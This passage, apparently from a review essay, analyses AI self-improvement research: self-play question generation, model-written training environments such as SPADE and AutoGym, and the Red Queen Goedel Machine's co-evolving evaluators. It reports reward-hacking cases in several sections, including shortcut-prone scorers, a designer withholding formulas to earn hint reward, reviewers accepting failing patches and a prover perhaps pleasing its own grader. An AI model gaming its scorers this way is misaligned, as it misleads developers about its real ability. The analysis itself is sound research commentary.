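Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of mathematics questions, using 128 answers to each question. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of judging, even though these models got a fair number of answers right. With some methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with the computing power used to train the model. The gap was also larger when a stronger model judged the answers and smaller when a stronger model produced them. On reasoning tasks beyond a model's existing ability, most models did not improve.

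Repeating the loop reduced the gap to about zero within a handful of rounds, no matter how capable the model was, and made the answers less varied. Something similar happened to R-Zero, although its larger models lasted longer. Both studies used small or older models, so the number of rounds may not apply to current ones.

These results cover only models that judge their own answers to a fixed set of questions, so they don't establish a general limit on self-improvement. An interpreter avoids the same decline because its accuracy doesn't depend on the model. In the example with 40 right answers out of 100, it would keep exactly those 40, and the gap would be 60 points. The gap would still close once the model solved all of the questions or none of them, which is why Absolute Zero keeps writing new questions.

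The formula also doesn't cover every way training could help. Song and colleagues note that practice on easy problems might make a model better at hard ones it never solved, though they did not observe this. They did find that a new model sometimes beat the filtered answers just by using the format a benchmark required, so some of the rise in any of these scores could come from better formatting.

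### Latent ability and new knowledge

If a model already gives the right answer in some of its attempts, training can make that answer more frequent without adding any new ability. Much of the gain from these loops may come from this. Zhao and colleagues scored one answer per problem, so a rise in their scores could reflect either new ability or greater reliability. A test would be to give the untrained model thousands of attempts at the problems that the trained one solves. If it never solved some of them, the training probably added new ability. The gain is useful in either case, since a model that is right 90% of the time can do work that one that is right 10% of the time can't.

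A closed loop can do more than this even though no new information comes in, because a model may not yet be able to use the information it has. The rules of arithmetic and the program in the earlier example determine that 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1, but someone who knows the rules still has to do the calculation. Absolute Zero's interpreter does many such calculations for the model, and training on the results can make the model more skilled.

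Schaul gives a more ambitious example. An agent writes proofs, and Lean checks each one. The agent earns a point for every new proof of a statement on a fixed list, and saves useful intermediate results to build on. In principle, it could eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The proof would be new to every mathematician, even though it would follow entirely from axioms that were in the system at the start.

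Calculation can't supply facts that the starting information doesn't determine. A closed system could prove theorems indefinitely without establishing whether a drug is safe, what a customer wants or how well a new training method works.

### Whether a model can ask beyond what it knows

Liu and colleagues, who built SPADE, argue that self-play without outside material suffers from information symmetry. The proposer and solver are the same model, or start as copies of one, so they have the same information. The proposer can't generate a useful question about a fact that neither has learned, and if it gets a fact wrong, the solver will probably make the same mistake.

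This argument is convincing for facts but much weaker for skills, because a proposer can set a problem it could not solve, such as predicting the output of a short but intricate program. The interpreter then supplies an answer that neither role knew. Information symmetry is therefore a serious problem for R-Zero, which has no interpreter to supply answers, and a smaller one for Absolute Zero.

In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger writes questions based on documents from a large collection. It therefore has information that the solver may lack, and answers can be checked against the text. *SPICE* reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents. Liu and colleagues also found documents critical to their system. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine instead. Its proposer writes questions whose answers take several searches to find, and it earns less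 reward for simple questions as the solver improves.

*SPICE* calls its documents a "near-inexhaustible" environment. New web pages keep appearing, so the system isn't closed in Schaul's sense. But people wrote most of the documents, and an answer taken from a text can be no more reliable than the text and the model's reading of it. The method replaces human-written questions with human-written reference material, which is far more plentiful but contains few answers to questions that people haven't yet worked out.

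### Longer and larger runs in 2026

Plateaus were still a central problem for this research in 2026. *R-Diverse* attributes many of them to a "diversity illusion". R-Zero penalises similar questions only within a batch, so its challenger can return to old ones in later rounds. It also judges similarity by wording, so questions that look different to it can still require nearly the same reasoning. *R-Diverse* keeps a record of past questions and compares questions by the skills they require. This improves what Schaul calls coverage, and the gains last for more rounds.

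*CoVerRL* tries to improve the feedback instead. One model alternates between answering questions and judging answers. It learns to judge from the voted labels, and then filters out answers that are popular but wrong. According to the paper, this keeps the reward accurate throughout training. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem-proving system that, for a similar purpose, adds a frozen model to score the proposer's conjectures.

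Such repairs may only postpone the problem. According to a summary of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training*, from March 2026, methods that reward a model using its own signals work safely on sets of up to 128 examples but can't scale indefinitely. *Agent0* likewise describes earlier self-evolving systems as limited by the model's inherent capabilities, and gives its agents tools to overcome that limit.

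Larger models seem to improve for longer before declining. R-Zero's decline came later in bigger models, Absolute Zero's gains grew with size, and Liu and colleagues got self-play to work in a model with 30 billion parameters. But even the R-Zero model that lasted longest, with 4 billion parameters, declined in the fourth round. Researchers diagnosed these failures from outside the loop, by comparing the labels with a stronger model's answers or testing the solver on human-made benchmarks. R-Zero's own signals showed little sign of the decline, because the challenger was rewarded for finding questions on which about half of the solver's answers agreed, and it kept finding them.

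## SPADE and environment synthesis: models that write whole training environments

Absolute Zero and R-Zero generate questions that need only an answer. An agent that handles refunds or repairs a server also needs an environment, with records that change as it works and a scorer that checks the result. Several groups have used language models to write such environments as code, usually without training the model that writes them. SPADE, from August 2026, trains that model along with the agent. If this works, people no longer write the tasks or the individual scorers, and premise 2 of the ceiling argument mostly fails, at least for training.

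### What environments cost, and why scorers are slow to write

Liu and colleagues, who built SPADE, write that major AI laboratories have been considering spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments and that startups have raised nine-figure sums to supply them, citing TechCrunch (2025) and PYMNTS (2026). The laboratories may not have spent that money, and these totals don't show the price of a single environment.

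*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) reports that generating a batch of 50 tasks with software cost $100 to $200, or $2 to $4 per task. In the main experiment, however, people also inspected every task that the researchers kept.

A model can quickly write a plausible online shop or filing system. Writing the scorer is harder, because it has to accept every correct outcome and reject every wrong one, including outcomes its author never thought of. In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build environments from research papers, and 79% of the accepted environments had needed at least one repair. They used a model to sort the repair records by type of fault. In 66% of the records, a check could not detect the failure it was supposed to catch. In 54%, a check inspected a different copy of the code, and in 37%, an agent could raise its score without doing the intended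 work. Instructions were incorrect or incomplete in 63%, and many records contained more than one kind of fault.

### AutoGym: the solution comes first

When a model writes a task first, a person or a second model acting as judge has to work out the right answer afterwards. Model judges are inconsistent and tend to favour longer answers. AutoGym, built at Amazon, instead starts with a blueprint that sets out the solution, the data the solution needs and the criteria for success. It then builds the environment and writes the question.

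In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint specifies which rows of an 800-row delivery log matter and where to find the company's standard. AutoGym builds the tables, then runs the solution steps on them to get the correct answer. Of the 96 relevant deliveries, 78 (81.25%) were on time, below the required 90%. The environment also contains traps. The log shows only 50 rows at a time, and the table of standards includes an 85% threshold for a different measure.

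An agent that picked the 85% threshold by mistake would still correctly conclude that the vendors were falling short, so a scorer that checked only the conclusion would give it full marks. AutoGym's scorer also requires the agent to report the on-time rate and identify the 90% threshold.

Noronha and colleagues tested whether they could control the difficulty of AutoGym's tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task eight times, and called a task hard if its average score was below 0.30. By this measure, 21.5% of the tasks in a set written by human experts were hard, compared with 39% of AutoGym's tasks when its difficulty settings were turned up.

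Before repairs, about 200 of the 350 candidate tasks (57%) counted as hard, compared with about 109 of the 280 that survived. Nearly half of the apparently hard tasks therefore dropped out or became easier once Noronha and colleagues fixed or removed the faulty ones. A loop that selects tasks its agent often fails will collect broken tasks along with hard ones.

AutoGym can also adjust to an agent by making a type of task easier if the agent succeeds less than 30% of the time and harder if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. People wrote that rule, and the model that generates the tasks stays the same. The evidence that agents benefit from training on AutoGym's tasks is thin, since Noronha and colleagues trained only one model, with 8 billion parameters, for 500 steps.

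### Envs-FORGE: the reference solution must pass

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, start from 100 existing tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They measure how often the current agent passes each one, then choose how a language model should rewrite it. The rewrite can make the task harder, easier or merely different, and it can stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones. For each of the six options, they predict the new pass rate, p, and calculate a score:

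F = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))

The score is highest when the agent is expected to pass half the time. Suppose the agent now passes a task 80% of the time. The method assumes that a harder version using the same skills lowers the pass rate by 25 points, to 55%, which gives a score of 0.97. It assumes that a harder version using neighbouring skills lowers the rate by about 16 points, which gives a score of 0.79. A different task of equal difficulty scores 0.32, so the method picks the harder version that uses the same skills. These changes are fixed guesses, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that every rewritten task shifts the pass rate by the assumed amount.

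The language model then rewrites the instructions, data, reference solution, tests and software environment together. The program builds the environment, runs the reference solution, and keeps the task only if the solution earns a reward of 1. This check removes tasks that crash and tasks whose tests conflict with the solution.

Requiring the reference solution to pass the tests can't catch a misunderstanding that the solution and tests share. If the instructions ask for the ten largest files, but the model writes both the solution and the tests for the ten newest, the reference solution passes and an agent that follows the instructions fails. Many SWE-bench tests likewise accepted the developers' own fix but rejected other correct ones. Tests that accept any output also meet the requirement, because it doesn't check that wrong solutions fail.

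Wu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 100 of these environments, and its score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 40.0% to 49.2%. Training on 100 environments from the best of three simpler methods, which apply the same kind of rewrite to every task, raised the score to 46.8%, so about three-quarters of the gain did not require choosing a rewrite for each task. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead over the best simpler method was 1.3 points, or six or seven tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues did not test the same pool of candidate tasks without the selection step.

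### RSI-Forge: research papers as tasks

Self-improving AI needs environments in which agents can practise research. RSI-Forge, built at Scale AI, makes them from papers published in 2026. The team screened 10,800 papers and found 2,117 suitable, about one in five. Each needed a numerical goal, a measured baseline, room for improvement, a metric that a script can compute, a method cheap enough to run and a licence that allows reuse. Even with an unlimited supply of papers, a system that relied on this method would practise only research that meets these criteria.

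One agent turns the paper into a task, with a simple starting solution, development data, held-out test data and a scorer. A second agent implements the paper's method using the paper and the materials a solver would see, but not the first agent's implementation. The environment passes only if this independent version beats the starting solution. A third agent reviews the work at every stage. In the main run, 180 of 213 attempts produced an accepted environment, and Wang and colleagues added 30 more with a different model.

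This is a stronger check than running the author's own solution, because the second agent has to understand the task from its description. But in the main run, all three agents were Claude Opus 5, so they may have shared some misunderstandings. The process also uses far more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, than Envs-FORGE does. The median environment took 170 million, though nearly all of the input was stored text that the agents reread. An Envs-FORGE task took about 29,000.

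In one environment, an agent estimates the weather from partial observations. The starting solution has an average error of 1.786, the paper's method gets 1.390, and the target, which may be unattainable, is 1.156. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and the target scores 1, the paper's method scores (1.786 − 1.390) / (1.786 − 1.156), or about 0.63. The scale can therefore measure improvements well beyond the published result.

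Agents often beat the published method. Wang and colleagues gave four models three successive attempts at each of 120 environments, carrying code and notes from one attempt to the next but leaving the models' weights unchanged. At least one model improved after its first attempt in 84% of environments, and at least one beat the reproduced method in 68 of the 120. Both measures are generous because only one of the four models had to succeed. But in 95% of the attempts that beat the published method, the agent did more than adjust numerical settings.

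Human experts rated 90 of the environments from 1 to 5. They gave high scores for room to improve on the starting solution (4.81) and for telling better attempts from worse ones (4.74), but only 3.09 for whether a task would still leave room for progress after one good idea. A panel of AI judges gave 3.98 on that last question, though the experts could see how agents had performed and the AI judges couldn't. The experts were also less confident than the AI judges that the scorers would resist shortcuts. A process that relied only on AI reviewers would probably overestimate how long its environments would last and how hard they were to cheat.

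### How SPADE rewards a good environment

SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments) uses one language model as both designer and agent. The designer reads a document, such as a physics problem from a website, and writes an environment as a Python program that includes the scorer and the usual "reset" and "step" commands. It is then shown its own code and writes a hint of a few sentences, which may explain a strategy but must not give away the exact answer. The agent plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.

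The designer's basic reward for an environment e with hint h is:

r<sub>D</sub>(e) = r̄<sub>A</sub>(e | h) − r̄<sub>A</sub>(e)

where r̄<sub>A</sub> is the agent's average score. Liu and colleagues call this hint-based regret. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the designer earns 0.5. An impossible environment earns 0, because the hint can't help, and so does one that the agent always solves. In one of SPADE's environments, the agent never won without the hint and always won with it. In another, its average score rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

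PAIRED estimated regret by training a rival agent. SPADE instead compares the agent with a version of itself that gets a hint, so it doesn't need to train a second model. It can also reward some tasks that neither of PAIRED's agents could solve, because the hint is written with knowledge of the code and may reveal a method the agent would not have found.

A designer could try to exploit this reward, for example by building a safe that opens only with the code 4719 and putting most of that code in the hint. The agent would nearly always succeed with the hint and fail without it, but it would learn nothing useful. SPADE makes this harder by having environments draw new random details at each reset, so a hint written in advance usually has to describe a method. This protection depends on the designer writing the environment that way.

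Liu and colleagues also prove that if neither role can do better by changing its behaviour, the agent plays every valid environment as well as it could without hints. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the agent to its best possible performance, and that the agent can learn to do without the hint anything it can do with it. The first assumption often failed in practice. With the two smaller models, measured regret was below zero for long stretches, meaning the agent did worse with the hint than without it. The second assumption excludes environments like the safe, where the agent can't learn to succeed without the hint.

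### The reward used in training

In training, regret supplies only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins without the hint. The designer earns this part in full if the win rate is between 40% and 60%, and less as the rate moves outside that range. PAIRED was meant to remove the need for people to choose such thresholds, but SPADE uses them again. Liu and colleagues changed the range to 20–40% partway through training their smallest model.

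This changes which environments score highest. The difficulty part falls linearly outside the target range, apparently reaching zero 25 points away, and regret seems to get full marks from 0.15 upwards. On that reading, the environment with success rates of 70% and 20% scores 0.4 for regret and 0.12 for difficulty, a total of 0.52. A game decided by a hidden coin toss, with a useless hint, scores 0.60, all of it for difficulty, because the agent wins half the time even though it can't learn anything from the game. The designer's instructions discourage games of luck, but the difficulty part, which is the larger part of the reward, favours them.

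Regret is also noisy. In the coin-toss game, the difference in win rate between two sets of 16 plays has a standard error of about 0.18, so even a useless hint would appear to raise the win rate by 0.15 or more about one time in five.

Liu and colleagues compared their hint-based reward with one that needs no hints and favours environments where the agent's success differs from its recent average for that skill. The average benchmark score was 58.3 with the hint-based version and 55.9 with the other. But the hint-based version also had the difficulty range, and the paper tests no variant with that range alone, so it is unclear how much the hints contributed.

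### Results at 30 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters for 400 steps on games the models wrote themselves, then tested them on eight mathematics, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks that were kept out of training. The largest model's average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The best competitor, trained on 400 hand-built environments, reached 53.0. SPADE's lead was 5.3 points with the largest model but less than 2 points with each of the smaller ones.

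About four-fifths of the 8.1-point gain came from four sets of computer-generated puzzles, the benchmarks most like the training games. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose by about a point each. The gains on science questions (5.4 points) and coding (4.1) are better evidence of general improvement, because those tasks are much less like the games. Training on the hand-built environments made the model slightly worse at mathematics, science and coding, which accounts for about 1.2 points of SPADE's lead.

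Liu and colleagues did not train SPADE on these eight benchmarks, but they reported the score from step 303, the checkpoint with the best average on them, so some of the 58.3 may be due to luck. They chose the checkpoints for the variants of SPADE in the same way, so comparisons between the variants are fairer.

In a second experiment, SPADE wrote environments in which an agent uses software tools to carry out a customer's requests. The largest model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of this kind of work, rose from 62.0 before training to 75.9 after. On two similar benchmarks, it gained 5.7 and 3.6 points. The designer was never shown any benchmark tasks, but its human-written instructions called for the same type of task, and the gains were largest on the benchmarks most similar to the tasks it wrote.

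At first the agent tried to work everything out before acting and could not recover when the environment rejected its answer. By step 300 it was gathering evidence before drawing a conclusion.

### What the documents and the memory do

Besides documents, the designer gets a memory of up to 200 past environments and the regret each produced, so it can write variations on the useful ones. Liu and colleagues removed these inputs and also tested a fixed set of environments written in advance by GPT-5.5, a stronger model from OpenAI. They measured variety as the effective number of distinct environments in every 100.

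| Version (30 billion parameters) | Average score | Different environments per 100 | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 | | |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 | 68 | Step 303 |
| No documents | 53.5 | 4 | Step 111 |
| No memory | 53.2 | 69 | Step 111 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 | 70 | Step 271 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | 12 | Step 175 |

Without documents to draw on, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. This fits the information-symmetry argument, since the variety came from documents people had written, as it did in SPICE.

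The version of SPADE with neither designer training nor memory produced environments as varied as the full version's, and they went through the same checks, but training on them left the model almost 10 points worse than no training at all. This is the clearest evidence that an environment can run properly and still not be worth learning from. It doesn't show whether the problem was the environments' difficulty or their scoring. It also doesn't show how much training the designer helps, because this version lacked memory as well.

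Liu and colleagues take the GPT-5.5 result as evidence that adapting to the agent matters more than having a stronger designer. But the GPT-5.5 set was also much less varied, though they produced it using a different procedure. A fairer test would give the agent a fixed set as varied as SPADE's.

### Faults that the checks missed

About 85% of the game programs SPADE wrote ran without changes, and automatic repairs fixed the most common errors. Before a game enters training, a program starts it, resets it and tries a few actions. This checks that the game doesn't crash, but not that it can be won or that winning requires any skill. A language model judged 97% to 98% of the games well-posed, but found an objectively checkable answer in only 90% to 93%.

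One game from the start of training, which the paper prints in full, can be won in a single action, even though the designer's instructions say that winning must take several. The player has to keep a car that he owns jointly with his elderly grandfather. One option on the opening menu, talking to the grandfather about transferring the title, always ends the game with full reward. An agent could learn to pick that option first without finding out about the loan, the will or the law.

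Tool-use environments go through two further checks. One resets the environment several times and looks for success conditions that cause errors. The other uses a language model to look for conditions that are impossible to meet or already met at the start. Faults still got through, such as in a banking environment where the customer asks the agent to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the scorer checks only whether the invoice was paid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't catch such omissions.

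Another fault appears in an environment from step 392, near the end of training. The first request is to find all new high-priority support tickets, and the scorer checks that there are exactly two. Finding tickets doesn't change how many there are, so the check gives the same result whether or not the agent looked. The designer's instructions specifically warn against this mistake.

A few examples can't establish how common such faults are, but they show that a model that has improved at choosing the right difficulty may not have improved at writing scorers. SPADE's reward does little to encourage that improvement. A faulty scorer lowers the designer's reward only if it makes the game too easy, too hard or insensitive to the hint. The designer could also raise its reward by withholding information and then supplying it in the hint. Over the run, the share of physics games that stated the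 governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the games got harder. That is plausible because the agent can sometimes work out the formula by experiment, but the reward would have favoured withholding the formula whether or not their interpretation is right.

### What people still supplied

People no longer wrote the individual environments, but they still decided much of their design. They chose the 15,000 documents for each experiment, the six skills the games should train, the Python interface and the target difficulty range. They also wrote the validity checks, pages of detailed instructions for the designer, and the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues list SPADE's inability to modify that algorithm as a limitation.

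The benchmarks also came from people. During the run, the agent's win rate in its self-made games rose from 30% to 62%, which could mean a better agent, easier games or scorers with more shortcuts. Only the outside benchmarks showed that the agent had become more capable. They also showed the damage in the version that lost 10 points.

### Whether improvement continued

None of these experiments shows improvement continuing without a plateau. Wang and colleagues stopped after three attempts per environment, and Wu and colleagues trained on a single set of 100 tasks. SPADE ran for longer and kept improving for longer than its variants, most of which peaked before step 200 and then declined. But its best average came at step 303 of 400. Liu and colleagues report that the gains held up late in the run, which is evidence of stability rather than continued growth.

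The environments changed less than one would expect from a constantly growing curriculum. The designer got better at choosing the difficulty, but the share of games that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to only 31%. The games stayed at about 320 lines of code and eight to ten turns, and once Liu and colleagues accounted for documents that the designer had reused, a simple classifier could barely distinguish early games from late ones. They conclude that the games became better matched to the agent while covering the same range of subjects.

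The run used only 1,513 of the 15,000 documents, so their supply was not the constraint. Liu and colleagues expect the designer's ability to set the limit, because it can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. A more capable model should therefore write richer environments, and the gains did grow with model size. In principle, an agent that improves by playing its own environments also becomes a better designer, since both roles share weights. Over 400 steps, the games showed little sign of this beyond better-judged difficulty and more finely graded rewards.

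## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: evaluators that improve with the agents

SPADE's reward gave its designer little reason to write better scorers. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM), which Iacob and colleagues introduced in June 2026 and have since revised, searches for better scorers directly. Its scorers, called evaluators, are models or agents that judge another agent's output. They improve in the same loop as the agents they judge. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to maintain their fitness, because their competitors are adapting too. If the method works, premise 2's assumption that the scorer stays fixed is wrong.

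### Judging an agent by its descendants

RQGM takes its search method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM; Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which judges an agent by its descendants' test results as well as its own. HGM pools these results and prefers to build on agents with a high pooled success rate. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks, but its two children pass 8 and 9 of 20. The pooled rate is 29 out of 60, or 48%. Agent B passes 10 of 20 and its children pass 13 and 14, for a pooled rate of 62%, so HGM is more likely to build on B. On two coding benchmarks, the pooled rate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with how productive an agent's line turned out to be, compared with between 0.27 and 0.44 for the measures that the DGM and another earlier system used.

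The theory behind HGM assumes that an agent's chance of passing a given task stays the same throughout the run. An evaluator that keeps improving breaks this assumption because it might accept a paper early in the run and reject the same paper later. Much of RQGM's design is meant to restore the assumption.

### One epoch of the search

RQGM divides a run into epochs, periods during which the evaluator in charge can't change. Each version in its archive is a folder of code that holds a task agent, an evaluator and a meta agent that can edit the whole folder, as in Zhang and colleagues' Hyperagents system. In one experiment, the task agent writes a machine-learning paper from a title and an abstract, and the evaluator is a reviewer that accepts or rejects papers.

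At the start of each epoch, the program freezes one reviewer. For the rest of the epoch, this reviewer judges the papers from every version's writer, giving 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The meta agents keep rewriting both writers and reviewers, so the archive gains new reviewers that could replace the frozen one.

The program tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of human labels or objective results for checking a changing evaluator. Here the anchor is a set of real papers and the conferences' decisions on them. A version's overall score gives equal weight to how well its writer does with the frozen reviewer and how well its own reviewer does on the anchor. The meta agent receives results for only a few training examples, and the program selects versions using separate validation data.

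At certain checkpoints, the program compares the frozen reviewer with the challengers. To guard against lucky scores, it ranks them by a cautious estimate that each reviewer's true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability. A challenger that got all five of its anchor papers right has an estimate of about 0.61, so it ranks below one that got 80 out of 100 right, whose estimate is about 0.73. The best challenger replaces the frozen reviewer for the next epoch only if its estimate is higher.

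### Why old scores have to go

When a new reviewer takes over, RQGM deletes every score that depended on the old one. Iacob and colleagues call this selective erasure, because it keeps results that the change doesn't affect, such as software tests and anchor scores.

Suppose the old reviewer accepted 9 of 10 papers by writer A. The new reviewer is stricter and accepts only 3 of A's next 10 papers. It accepts 5 of 10 papers by writer B, a version created after the reviewer changed. If the old scores were kept, A's record would be 12 out of 20 (60%) and B's would be 5 out of 10 (50%), so the search would rank A higher. Without the old scores, A has 30% and B has 50%, so the search ranks B higher, in line with the new reviewer's decisions.

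Iacob and colleagues tested this by running the search without erasure. The ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above), and the search kept returning to the same versions. One replaced reviewer regained its place. Replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores accumulated.

The design limits the extra work that erasure creates. The program stores the papers, so the new reviewer can judge them again without anyone rewriting them, and it does this only for versions that the search returns to. Checkpoints also become rarer, because each comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before. In the main runs, which had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, this schedule limits the total number of scores exposed to erasure across all checkpoints to 24,576. With a checkpoint after every evaluation, the total could reach about 75 million.

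### What the replacement rule guarantees

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true score on the anchor and b(e) the program's estimate of it. Suppose every estimate is within η of the truth. The program picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, e<sub>new</sub>, from a group that includes the current one, e<sub>old</sub>. Then:

Q(e<sub>new</sub>) ≥ b(e<sub>new</sub>) − η ≥ b(e<sub>old</sub>) − η ≥ Q(e<sub>old</sub>) − 2η

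The first step holds because the new evaluator's estimate is at most η too high, the second because the new evaluator had the highest estimate, and the third because the old evaluator's estimate is at most η too low. If the estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, an evaluator with a true score of 80% can't be replaced by one with a true score below 74%.

This limits the damage from any one replacement, but small losses could add up over many. With perfect estimates, η is zero and every replacement is a real gain on the anchor.

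If the estimates are perfect, the process must also end. On an anchor of N equally weighted items, each new evaluator gets at least one more item right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. Once an evaluator agrees with every label, no challenger can beat it. Premise 3 therefore still applies to the anchor, even though the evaluator changes.

The guarantee also covers only the anchor. It doesn't ensure that the new evaluator will be better at judging the agents' output, which may look quite different from the anchor's examples.

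### Coding with an evolving reviewer

In the coding experiments, RQGM's coder still had to pass ordinary software tests, and a second agent reviewed its patches. The comparison system, HGM-H, combines HGM's search with editable meta agents and keeps its evaluation fixed. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a low reasoning setting and had the same number of evaluations.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents modify existing codebases, RQGM's best coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and HGM-H's solved 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks and only one search per system, the difference could easily be luck.

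The timing also makes it unlikely that better evaluators explain the gap. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it created the winning coder. Every reviewer it used before the last one accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so its verdicts gave the search almost no information. By the time the winning coder appeared, the reviewers' anchor scores had risen from 0.03 to 0.22, but the reviewers were not noticeably better at judging its rivals' patches.

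The final reviewer, whose anchor score was 0.48, differed from its predecessors mostly in being stricter, but its judgement was also somewhat better. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors, and 47% of the passing ones, compared with 89%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on passing and failing patches, rose from 0.52 to 0.64 (guessing would score 0.50). The final reviewer was also the only one to apply each patch to a scratch copy of the code before deciding, which may be why it did better.

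On the Polyglot programming exercises, RQGM's best coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%) and HGM-H's solved 116 (69.9%). The difference could again be due to chance, but RQGM used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. A review takes one call to the model, whereas testing a coder on a new task takes many, so reviews provide extra scores with fewer calls, though a fixed reviewer might have saved just as many tokens.

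*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* offers another reason to develop the coder and the reviewer together. On Polyglot, 90% of the accepted changes were to code that the two agents share, so a single repair could help both. One such repair made the program retry when it could not read a model's answer. This benefit comes more from sharing code than from improving the test.

### Papers judged by a panel of models

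Improving the evaluator should matter most in work that no program can score. For paper writing, Iacob and colleagues took the best writer from each search and had it produce 100 papers. Four model reviewers then judged each paper. On average, they accepted 21.8% of the papers by HGM-H's writer and 40.5% of those by RQGM's. The averages hide large disagreements, which are easier to see next to each reviewer's acceptance rate for 100 real conference submissions:

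| Reviewer | HGM-H writer | RQGM writer | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana (prompt written by people) | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Hyperagents | 12% | 40% | 25% |
| HGM-H | 64% | 86% | 45% |
| RQGM | 10% | 31% | 32% |

The RQGM reviewer on this panel comes from the same search as the RQGM writer, so it might favour that writer. Leaving it out doesn't change the result much, since the other three reviewers accepted an average of 26% of HGM-H's papers and 44% of RQGM's. Finding RQGM's best writer took five times as many tokens as finding HGM-H's, but another RQGM writer, found with about as many tokens as HGM-H's, averaged 38.8%. So RQGM's writers are better at getting papers accepted by model reviewers.

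It is less clear that the reviewer's continued improvement caused this. HGM-H's writer had to learn from the Sakana reviewer, which rejected 99% of the writer's final papers and so gave the search little signal about which changes helped. A fixed reviewer of moderate strictness would have been a fairer comparison.

Another experiment, with a smaller model, suggests that a more lenient fixed reviewer has the opposite problem. The fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer be used to distinguish good papers from better ones. This didn't happen in the runs where the reviewer could change. But each run scored its writer with its own reviewer, so the results don't show which run produced the best papers.

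Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert read the papers. The writer started as a single call to a language model without tools, and none of the changes listed for its winning lineage gave it a way to run experiments. It had to write a convincing paper around an abstract, apparently without doing the research. The 86% acceptance rate from one of the reviewers may therefore reflect how that reviewer judges papers more than how good the papers are.

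### Proofs, graders and a robot

Graders of mathematical proofs improved when measured against a clearer standard, an anchor set of International Mathematical Olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts. RQGM's grader was 9% more accurate than those of earlier self-improving systems, and the search found it with about a third of the tokens HGM-H used. Early in the run, the grader was instructed to be especially strict. Later instructions were more lenient, telling it to accept proofs that differ from the reference solution or cite standard theorems briefly. This change brought its grades closer to the experts' and produced the largest single gain in any winning line of the three main runs.

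Whether the better grader led to better proofs is harder to say. Three graders scored proofs of 20 problems by each system, and by a pipeline that people had designed and that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. These are the average scores out of 7:

| Prover | ProofAutoGrader | HGM-H grader | RQGM grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed pipeline | 4.05 | 4.10 | 4.05 |
| HGM-H | 3.55 | 3.65 | 4.00 |
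| RQGM | 3.85 | 4.20 | 4.95 |

RQGM's prover has the best average score across all three graders, 4.33 compared with 4.07 for the human-designed pipeline. But that lead comes entirely from RQGM's own grader. The other two give RQGM's prover an average of 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. They also give full marks to slightly fewer proofs from RQGM's prover than from HGM-H's, even though the search rewarded full marks.

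RQGM's grader agrees most closely with human experts, so it may be recognising good proofs that the other graders miss. The prover may instead have learned to write whatever this grader scores highly. Human grading of the 60 proofs would settle the question.

The objective that changes between epochs can be a benchmark with changing tasks instead of a model. In a robot curriculum, the search reached jumping in all five runs, compared with three out of five for the alternative. If the method made no difference to which eight of the ten runs succeeded, chance would produce a split this favourable 22% of the time.

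### Self-rewarding training without an anchor

In self-rewarding training, a model learns from the answers it rates highly itself, usually with no fixed set of labels to check its ratings against. A model that gives higher ratings to confident, well-organised prose will learn to produce more of it. If the next version rates answers the same way, the scores can keep rising while the answers get no better. This gradual departure from what people wanted is called drift.

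Iacob and colleagues present the anchor as protection against drift, but they assert that unanchored evaluators drift without measuring it. Studies they cite make the claim plausible, finding that model judges tend to favour text they recognise as their own, even when it is worse than the alternative. Other research has found that models can learn a general skill of looking for gaps in an evaluator and adapt it when the evaluator changes, so replacing the evaluator doesn't remove the danger.

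R-Zero had a similar problem, as its labels became measurably less accurate during training, although its solver votes on answers instead of rating them. Including questions with known answers in the training loop would have revealed the decline there, provided that those questions got harder too.

RQGM's anchor works similarly. A reviewer that starts to prefer flashy papers will disagree with more of the conferences' decisions, score worse on the anchor and have less chance of taking over. This is an advantage over a loop that checks its judgement only against itself. Iacob and colleagues also cite a system that evolved its measures of quality alongside agents' skills, in which checks against known answers kept those measures reliable.

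### What the anchor misses

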